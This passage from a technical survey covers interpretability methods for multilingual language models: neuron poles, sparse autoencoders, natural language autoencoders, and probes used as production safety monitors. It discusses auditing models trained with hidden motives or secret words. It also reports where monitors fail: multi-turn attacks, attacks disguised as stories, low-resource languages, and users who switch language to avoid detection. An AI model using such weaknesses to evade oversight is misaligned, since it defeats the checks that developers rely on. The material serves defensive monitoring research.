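Another of their conclusions doesn't fit their figures. They tested 70 sentences that are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana*, and report that the model leans towards Spanish from layer 4 onwards. At layer 8, 77% of these sentences were closest to the Portuguese average. At layer 16, 68% were closest to the French average, as were 97% of the sentences with a clearly Portuguese context. The averages came from parliamentary speeches and the test sentences from news, which may have distorted the distances. Anyone who classifies text by its nearest average should first test the method on a second kind of text.

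### Whether most neurons need taking apart

SAEs and ROTATE both assume that single neurons are too mixed to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata considers a neuron's positive and negative activations, its two poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function and another 7% had two related ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata argues that seemingly arbitrary mixing is often a chain of related uses, as in a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself".

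In November, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora and colleagues had already found that tracing a model's computation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features.

If this holds up, the case for dictionaries becomes much weaker. Reading neurons requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error. Llama-3.1-8B has about 917,000 neuron poles, slightly fewer than the 1.05 million features in the narrower Llama Scope SAEs for its residual stream. Labelling all the poles would cost about $1,000 at the token counts and prices used for ROTATE.

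The 90% figure calls for some caution. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, but the standard for success may have changed along with the tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures as like for like. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture.

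Paulo and colleagues' earlier labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B scored close to guessing, far below their labels for SAE features, which is also evidence against clean neurons. But a label that covers both poles could score badly even if each pole has a single function, as seems to be the case for neuron 9005. Repeating the test separately for each pole would be an easy way to settle part of the argument.

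In a multilingual model, a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still have unrelated roles in different languages, because Korean and English text, for example, rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues' partly Korean neuron was an example, although it came from a very small model. An audit on mostly English text could find one main role and miss the Korean one. To rule this out, researchers would have to sample each pole's activations separately in every language they care about.

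Even if every neuron were perfectly clean, neurons would describe only the feed-forward networks. SAEs can also describe attention outputs and the residual stream, and they give a shorter list for each token. Llama Scope uses about 50 features per token, while all 14,336 neurons in a layer have some activation. For a multilingual project with a small budget, starting with the neurons and their poles still seems sensible, with an SAE trained or reused only where the neuron labels fail. The table compares what each approach requires.

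| Method | Text needed | Training needed | Labels | Multilingual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | None for weights, a prompt for activations | None | Lists of tokens that someone has to interpret | Llama-2 in Chinese, German, French and Russian; hard to read for scripts split into many tokens |
| Concept Lens | A prompt, and text for calibration | Light calibration for each model | The model proposes phrases | Only indirect, from splitting words that are normally one token |
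| ROTATE | None to find channels, examples to describe them | 6.7 to 26 H100-hours per layer of Llama-3.1-8B | A language model describes each channel | Single examples, such as "until" in three languages |
| Weight-based account of features | None | A trained SAE | Lists of tokens and automatic thresholds | Single examples; the spelling test works against mixed scripts |
| Difference of means | Text in both languages, ideally parallel | None | Known beforehand | Reproduced the switch to English in Gemma-3-4B |
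| Probe | Labelled text, such as 5,000 sentences per language | A small classifier | Known beforehand | About 200 varieties in Llama 3.2 1B |
| Neurons read pole by pole | Examples, ideally from every language | None | One for each pole | LAPE and DLN tests of language neurons, but not of whether a pole keeps one job across languages |

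## Translating activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders, vocabulary projection and probes all describe an activation using a fixed list of features, tokens or chosen concepts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead generates a short English text about the activation, so nobody has to label units one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same design at about the same time.

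### How the training works

An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. If R(z) is its attempt, training minimises

loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where E is the average over many activations, all scaled to length 1. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

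FVE = 1 − E ‖h − R(z)‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. This is the stricter of the two versions of explained variance used for SAEs.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. Gradients can't pass through written text, so the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with below-average error more likely. If four descriptions of a token in a French recipe give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

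This objective does not require readable text. Before training, a copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting away from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

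### What it costs

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the procedure for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. They ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions per activation. This makes 1,024,000 descriptions of up to 150 tokens each, or at most 154 million tokens. For the larger Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 H100s to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Excluding the warm start, this is 576 H100-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 an hour. Each NLA also covers only one layer.

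Using an NLA can cost more than training it. The original verbalizers generate about 500 tokens per activation, which costs a quarter of a cent at $5 per million output tokens. The $2,600 estimated earlier for labelling every Qwen-Scope feature of Qwen3-8B would pay for about a million descriptions. Those labels can be reused on any amount of text, while an NLA has to generate a new description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

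Describing a sentence's activations takes the most output tokens in languages that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. At the rates in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, describing the activation at every token of one sentence takes about 25,000 output tokens in Latin script and 179,000 in the Myanmar script.

Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation needed by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. How well this works depends on how widely the information is spread through the text. In models trained to hide a secret word, the word appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the reply, so wider windows diluted it. When a model had invented a fact, wider windows made the invention easier to detect until they extended beyond the invented passage. A text's language is present throughout, so averaging should work well for identifying it.

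The verbalizer may also be able to label SAE features with little compute. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave it feature directions instead of activations and got passable labels for some of the features. They call the trial very unscientific and don't know why it works.

### What the descriptions can reveal

Anthropic developed NLAs mainly for auditing, which means checking a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. In one test, an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. It had no access to the training data in either case.

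Bazzani and Mossing built tests with answers that are easier to check. One uses 849 English essays by people with nine first languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Tagalog, Thai and Urdu. They removed essays that stated or directly implied the answer, then had the NLA describe activations at five random positions in each remaining essay. They asked Qwen3-8B for the writer's first language, giving it the essay in one condition and the descriptions in the other, and worded the question 32 ways. They ran the same comparison for the ages of bloggers and the historical periods of books. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text.

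This suggests that Qwen3-8B's activations contain traces of a writer's first language that the model doesn't use when asked directly. But the comparison used 40 descriptions per essay, eight for each position, and the verbalizer is a separately trained model that may make inferences of its own. Claude Opus 4.8 identified first languages much more accurately from the essays alone, so a stronger model is a better choice when the only goal is to learn the writer's background. The NLA is useful for finding out what Qwen3-8B itself represents.

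Lower reconstruction error is an unreliable guide to when to stop training. All of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but performance got worse at recognising a book's period and naming the method behind a mathematical answer, and stayed flat at identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

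A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be mostly false. The blog post *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* shows this with Qwen2.5-7B. It compares an NLA trained normally with one whose warm start used false statements that Claude was told to write about each text. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Claude graded only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims as plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal one's, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

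One reason a mostly invented description can still score well is that its last paragraph usually quotes the final token, and Claude nearly always quoted it correctly even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, so most of the score can come from a few correct words at the end.

Larger models do better. Although the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details.

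Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor can be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The test used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each description by how closely its reconstruction matched the real activation. The original description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one changed claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that figure is 47% to 73%, which includes 50%, so the result could be due to chance.

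The result could also be explained by false claims in the original descriptions, which Denamganaï assumed were true and didn't check. Suppose the reconstructor always favored a true claim over a false one and chose at random when both were false. If a fifth of the original claims were true, it would still pick the original only 60% of the time, and the blog post found even fewer true claims in a similar NLA. So the test can't distinguish a reconstructor that ignores truth from a verbalizer that rarely writes true claims. Either would be a problem for someone who relies on the descriptions.

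The reconstruction error gives more direct evidence that the reconstruction depends little on whether the claims are true. Falsifying one claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, though the rewording also changed more words.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. For example, the first half of the description "a Spanish recipe, which the model is translating into English internally" may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second half could then be false without making the reconstruction worse, and a reader can't tell which half training has tested.

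The original paper reports several pieces of evidence in favour of the descriptions. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Editing a description can also change what the model writes. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method.

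Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that "rabbit" points to the right region of activation space. The evidence for what the state does there came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also object that independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden motives and beliefs, which auditors most want to find.

This second objection matters less for multilingual work because researchers know a text's language, script, topic and grammar, and can check claims about them. The objection still applies fully to claims about how the model processes the text, such as whether it uses English as an intermediate language.

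Bazzani and Mossing found a partial remedy for false claims in the verbalizer's descriptions. For 50 extra steps at the end of training, they rewarded claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true and penalised those it judged false. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to write vague descriptions.

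### Reusing an NLA after fine-tuning

Training a new NLA for every modified version of a model would be expensive. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an existing one still works. They took the released NLAs for four models and applied them to 20 fine-tuned versions of each. Each version had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model:

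| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The NLAs mostly still work after this light fine-tuning, except in Llama on prompts about the secret word. The gains in FVE don't necessarily mean that the descriptions improved. Blasi Núñez and colleagues always divide the error by the original model's variance, so FVE also rises if fine-tuning makes activations more alike and easier to reconstruct.

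*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models of the same kind and found the secret word in the descriptions at 14–27% of token positions, so an auditor who read the descriptions at several positions would have a good chance of finding it.

Heavier training can make an NLA unusable. This happened when the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was used on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly code. Developers often adapt a model to a new language by continuing its training on large amounts of text in that language. These training runs are usually much smaller than Qwen2.5-Coder's, but developers should still measure the FVE before reusing an NLA. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) proposes sharing one verbalizer across several models, so that each model needs only a small adapter instead of a retrained NLA.

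### Models that answer questions about activations

An NLA's description may leave out what a researcher wants to know. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, instead trains a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are known from the prompt. For example, if the prompt told an assistant to discuss quantum paradoxes, the researchers know the right answer to a question about its topic. Activation oracles, by Karvonen and colleagues, add an earlier training stage in which the model learns to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation.

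Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a simple version of this first stage, in which the model reproduces the 1 to 50 tokens before the activation. It took less compute than NLA training and often prepared a model about as well for answering questions. But rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction, and the oracle can sometimes guess an answer from the question itself. For example, when asked whether a model identifies the user as a Russian speaker, it can give a plausible answer without reading much from the activation.

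Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the methods on three Qwen models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. Answers averaged 3.18 with activation oracles and 2.67 with NLAs, while an agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The highest score, 3.55, came from a method that combines vocabulary projection with steering and needs no training.

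### Text in other languages

NLAs write in English, and most of their known training text is English too. Bazzani and Mossing used FineWeb, an English web corpus. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft lists the training text for a released Qwen2.5-7B pair as half filtered FineWeb and half WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat includes many languages, but kitft doesn't give their shares.

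No published test seems to systematically measure how accurate NLA descriptions are on non-English text. The closest evidence comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, which switched to Arabic, Chinese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions referred to the language well before the model started writing in it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The NLA was clearly picking up information about language, but the prompts were in English.

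Translating the descriptions into French lowered the FVE only slightly. The reconstructor can therefore use French descriptions, but this doesn't show that the verbalizer can interpret activations from French text. One published excerpt, from the translated knowledge test MMMLU, contains the phrase "Hausa/Yoruba". MMMLU has a Yoruba version but no Hausa one, so the description identified the right region, but only one of the two languages it named was correct.

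The verbalizer learned to write English whatever the activation contains, so its English description of a Hindi sentence is not evidence in the dispute over whether the model's middle layers process Hindi through English.

A direct test could use the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B:

1. Take 300 FLORES+ sentences in English, Spanish, Russian, Tamil, Burmese, Yoruba and Hindi, with Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Describe the activation at the last token of each.
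2. Compute the FVE separately for each version, and use that version's own average activation as h̄.
3. Have a judge compare each claim about the content with the English sentence. The judge then doesn't need to read Burmese. Score each description against an unrelated sentence as well, to see how many claims fit by accident.
4. Where a description names the right language, replace it with a close relative, such as Marathi for Hindi, and check whether the reconstruction gets worse.
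5. Add pairs that differ in something English doesn't mark. Turkish *geldi* and *gelmiş* both mean "came", but the second usually indicates that the speaker didn't see it happen. If the descriptions never reflect this difference although a probe can detect it, the verbalizer is missing information that the model has.

The FVE depends heavily on the choice of h̄ in the second step. Suppose the average squared distance of Burmese activations from the average over all languages is 1.0, and 0.6 of this is the squared distance between the Burmese average and the overall one. The description "Burmese text" could then have an FVE of 0.6 if h̄ is the overall average, despite giving no information about the sentence beyond its language, but would have an FVE of 0 if h̄ is the Burmese average.

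The first four steps need 2,400 descriptions, which would take 20 hours to collect through Neuronpedia's free interface at its limit of 120 requests an hour. Researchers would have to run the reconstructor themselves. With 300 sentences per version, the share of sentences whose theme the NLA gets right has a margin of error under 6 percentage points.

Gemma should also translate every sentence into English. If it translates the Burmese well but the descriptions are wrong, the NLA is probably the problem, and the next step would be to retrain it on multilingual text. If the translations are wrong too, Gemma may not represent the sentences' meaning, and a better verbalizer wouldn't help.

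## Running these methods on a deployed model's traffic

A monitor on a deployed model has to process every message in whatever language users write, so the compute needed per token usually matters more than the compute needed for training.

### Compute, storage and delay

Running Qwen3-8B on one token takes about two operations per weight, or 16 billion. Encoding one layer's activation with a Qwen-Scope SAE means multiplying 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 65,536 rows, which takes 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 = 537 million operations. A linear probe has only one row, so it takes 8,192 operations.

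| Method | Extra operations per token | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a neuron | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| SAE, one layer | 0.54 billion | 3.4% |
| Vocabulary projection, one layer | 1.24 billion | 7.8% |
| SAEs, all 36 layers | 19.3 billion | 121% |
| NLA description of 500 tokens | 8 trillion | 500 times as much |

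Qwen-Scope uses TopK, so checking whether one SAE feature is active requires computing all of them, even if a monitor uses only ten. Switching to a fixed threshold, as He and colleagues did for Llama Scope, would in principle let the monitor compute just those ten rows, for about 82,000 operations. The developer would then have to measure every firing rate again.

Storing one layer's activations takes 8 kilobytes per token, or about 8 terabytes a day for a service that handles a billion tokens daily. For a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire needed about 33 terabytes to store one layer's compressed activations for 3 billion tokens. Storing only the 50 active features, with two bytes for each feature's index and two for its strength, takes about 200 bytes per token. This is a fortieth of the 8 kilobytes needed for the full activations, but it leaves out the reconstruction error.

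Generating descriptions also adds a delay. If an NLA writes 100 tokens per second, a 500-token description takes five seconds. The verbalizer is as large as the model, so describing one activation per message would use about as much compute as writing a 500-token reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, when there was far less text to examine than in live traffic.

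### A toxicity detector in 13 languages

In *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, the Qwen team tested whether SAE features can detect toxic text without training a separate classifier. They used 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, including English, Russian, Hindi, Tatar and Amharic. For each language, they selected features on 4,000 texts and tested them on the other 1,000, with equal numbers of toxic and clean texts. A feature fires on a text if it is active on any token, and its score is

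Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean)

A feature that fires on 85% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.80. The detector uses the one to ten highest-scoring features at a layer and flags a text if any of them fires.

In English, the best layers were middle to late ones, with F1 scores above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a few features helped little. A detector that flagged every text would score 0.67 on this balanced test. The Qwen team doesn't compare the detector with a linear probe trained on the same texts, so the result doesn't show that an SAE's performance justifies using 65,536 times as much compute.

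The team also tested the English features on the other languages. They worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. Qwen models handle Chinese very well, so a lack of training text is unlikely to explain the Chinese result. Similarity to English probably matters more, since European languages also shared the most features with each other. Features transferred better in the larger model. These scores are slightly optimistic because the team used the test texts to choose the best layer for each language.

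Developers may not need to rely on transfer between languages, because finding features in each language takes few examples. With a tenth of the data, about 400 labelled texts per language, the detector kept about 99% of its F1 score on average over the 13 languages. Choosing a layer is also easy, since the layer with the highest-Δ feature was usually the best or close to it. In harder languages, combining the best features from several layers often helped, but each extra layer adds 3.4% to the compute for Qwen3-8B.

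One accidental activation is enough to flag a text, so false alarms will be more common in languages that need more tokens to say the same thing. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 1,000, it would flag 5% of clean sentences in Latin script and 30% in the Myanmar script, based on the token counts in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*.

### Reducing unwanted switches into another language

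Multilingual models occasionally insert words in a language the user didn't request. The Qwen team found that the Chinese feature grows stronger over the tokens before a switch into Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction at the last layer, just before the switch, made switches less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect. In one example, an English answer had drifted into Chinese. The team ranked the features by strength and identified feature 6159, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

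Suppressing a feature during generation requires an intervention at every step, so the team also built the correction into fine-tuning. They chose features by Deng and colleagues' monolinguality score and added a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × average of Σ ReLU(f − α)

Here f is a Chinese feature's value before the SAE sets negative values to zero, and α is the feature's usual average in the language of the training text. The sum runs over the Chinese features and is averaged only over text in other languages. If a feature's usual average in French is −2, then on French text a value of 1 adds 3 to the sum and a value of −3 adds nothing. After training, the model runs without the SAE, so the method adds no compute per token.

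The table shows the percentage of responses that switched into each language after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples:

| Training | Chinese, 1.7B | Russian, 1.7B | Korean, 1.7B | Chinese, 8B | Russian, 8B | Korean, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Penalty baseline | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
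| With the SAE loss | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The SAE loss works very well in the small model, but in the 8-billion-weight model it lowers switching into Chinese by only 31%, leaving the rate barely below the baselines'. Contrary to the team's claim, the method doesn't beat every baseline everywhere. With 110,000 examples, reinforcement learning did slightly better for Russian in the larger model (0.06% against 0.07%). Using the SAE loss to train the larger model against Chinese also lowered its score by 2.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 2.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but raised it by 2.4 on a coding test.

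The team's other applications are less directly about language. They generated 4,000 safety examples to activate features that the existing training data had missed. Training on these gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72.0% for 4,000 randomly generated examples. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests, since the success rate of harmful requests rose from 20% to 24%. The team also used steering to produce endlessly repetitive answers as bad examples for reinforcement learning, which reduced repetition much faster than ordinary training. They also estimated how redundant a benchmark's questions are from the features it activates. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured by running many models.

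### What developers run in production

Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards present-day safety work. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that read only text less effective. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

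Google has published a more detailed account of a production system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. A probe scores every token, and the difficulty is combining the scores when a prompt can have a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged them missed 99.1% of attacks placed in long prompts. The probe they selected instead computes

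score = max over windows of (Σ a·v / Σ a)

where v is a token's score, a is a learned weight for how much the token matters, and each window covers ten tokens. It missed only 3.0% of those attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

This probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so it can be low even when the probe misses many attacks. On its own, the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

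Kramár and colleagues report results on nine test sets but don't break them down by language. The ten-token window could be a problem for text in the Myanmar script, where it covers only 3% of an average sentence. The short coverage may not matter much, because each activation carries information from earlier tokens, but it would be worth testing.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model, trained an SAE on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a classifier on the SAE's features. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained the classifier only on synthetic messages.

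On real messages, the SAE classifier found more personal information than classifiers trained on the raw activations. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompted language models with similar accuracy. The same Llama model had an F1 score of 96% with the SAE classifier and 51% when prompted. But a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE classifier on exact matches and better when partial matches counted. Goodfire prefers the SAE mainly because developers can add new classifiers to it with little extra training or compute.

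The results on real messages combine English and Japanese. On synthetic data, SAE features beat raw activations in Japanese but not in English. The Japanese test used a different SAE and the chat version of Llama, so language may not be the only cause of the difference.

Single neurons need even less preparation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they promote, without training or labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models, so they are a good first thing to try when debugging.

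### An English-trained probe in other languages

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in English and tested them on translations into nine other languages. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions in the easy test and were worded similarly to harmful ones in the hard test. The table gives AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

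| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
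| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy test alone would suggest that the probe works in Amharic, but on the hard test it does little better than guessing. Bad translation explains at most part of this gap. Vietnamese and Telugu had similar scores when Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English, yet in Qwen the probe lost 0.019 in Vietnamese and 0.208 in Telugu. Back-translation can miss a small change in wording that makes a harmless request sound harmful, so speakers of each language should check the hard examples. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more accuracy, but nine languages are too few to separate this effect from that of a lack of training text.

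Even a probe that ranks requests well needs a suitable threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds set on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer should therefore set the threshold on messages from the deployed service, separately for each language.

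Choosing a layer can also involve a trade-off. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that languages share safety-related features mostly in the middle layers, while the safety signal is strongest in the late layers, where English features overlapped least with those of other languages. A monitor trained only on English may therefore work poorly in other languages if it uses the layer that works best in English.

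### How many messages a monitor would miss

Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and one in 1,000 is relevant to the monitor, whatever the language. The number missed is

missed = N × Σ (w × r × m)

where N is the number of messages, w a language's share of them, r the share of its messages that are relevant and m the miss rate. All the inputs in this example are assumed. The English and Russian miss rates are close to Karne's for single features at layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, where Serbian in Cyrillic reached 35%.

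| Language | Share of traffic (assumed) | Relevant messages | Miss rate (assumed) | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 600 | 7% | 42 |
| Spanish | 15% | 150 | 12% | 18 |
| Russian | 10% | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Hindi | 10% | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Amharic | 5% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | 12.5% | 125 |

The monitor misses half of the relevant Amharic messages, even though its overall miss rate is only 12.5%. The overall rate also depends on people not changing language to avoid detection. If the senders of 200 relevant English messages switched to Amharic, the monitor would miss 211 messages instead of 125.

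Adding a second feature would probably reduce the number of missed Amharic messages by less than half. If two features each missed half of the messages independently, together they would miss a quarter, but features found mostly on English text will probably fail on many of the same messages. A more reliable fix is to send all the Amharic messages to a prompted language model, which is practical because they make up only 5% of the traffic. If that model missed 20% of the relevant ones, the monitor would miss 10 Amharic messages a day instead of 25.

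If the monitor flags 0.7% of irrelevant messages, it raises about 7,000 false alarms a day alongside 875 correct flags, so only one flag in nine is correct. Blocking every flagged message would therefore affect many ordinary users, but the monitor could still be used to select messages for a more expensive model to check.

### Choosing a method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to choosing concrete problems and measuring progress on them. Choosing a method can likewise start with the problem and a test of whether the method solves it.

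| Purpose | Small budget | Larger budget | With many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how a model handles languages | LAPE or DLN neurons, or a released SAE | A multilingual SAE at a few layers, with interventions | Use parallel text, and include related languages and romanised versions |
| Debugging a bad answer | Rank neurons or released SAE features on that answer, then suppress the likeliest | NLA descriptions of a few tokens | Check that the suppression leaves related languages intact |
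| Monitoring traffic | A probe on the model's own activations | A probe that passes uncertain cases to a language model, or an SAE classifier if training data are scarce | Train and set thresholds on every major language, and send languages that fail the test to a language model |

A method that passes a test in English still needs these steps before it monitors a multilingual service:

1. List the languages and scripts in the traffic, including romanised text, and decide how costly a miss and a false alarm would be.
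2. For each major language, have speakers write or correct at least 100 relevant messages and a similar number of harmless ones with similar wording. Add ordinary traffic to measure false alarms. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless messages, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%.
3. Set the threshold on half of the messages and measure misses and false alarms on the other half. Test short and long messages separately.
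4. Run a keyword filter, a small fine-tuned classifier and a prompted language model on the same messages. If one of them does as well for less money, use it instead.
5. Put the miss rates and the real traffic mix into the coverage formula, and publish the rate for each language next to the total.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model changes. The study of base and distilled models found that probes stayed about as accurate on two kinds of successor, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The test is still necessary because the old threshold may not suit the new model.
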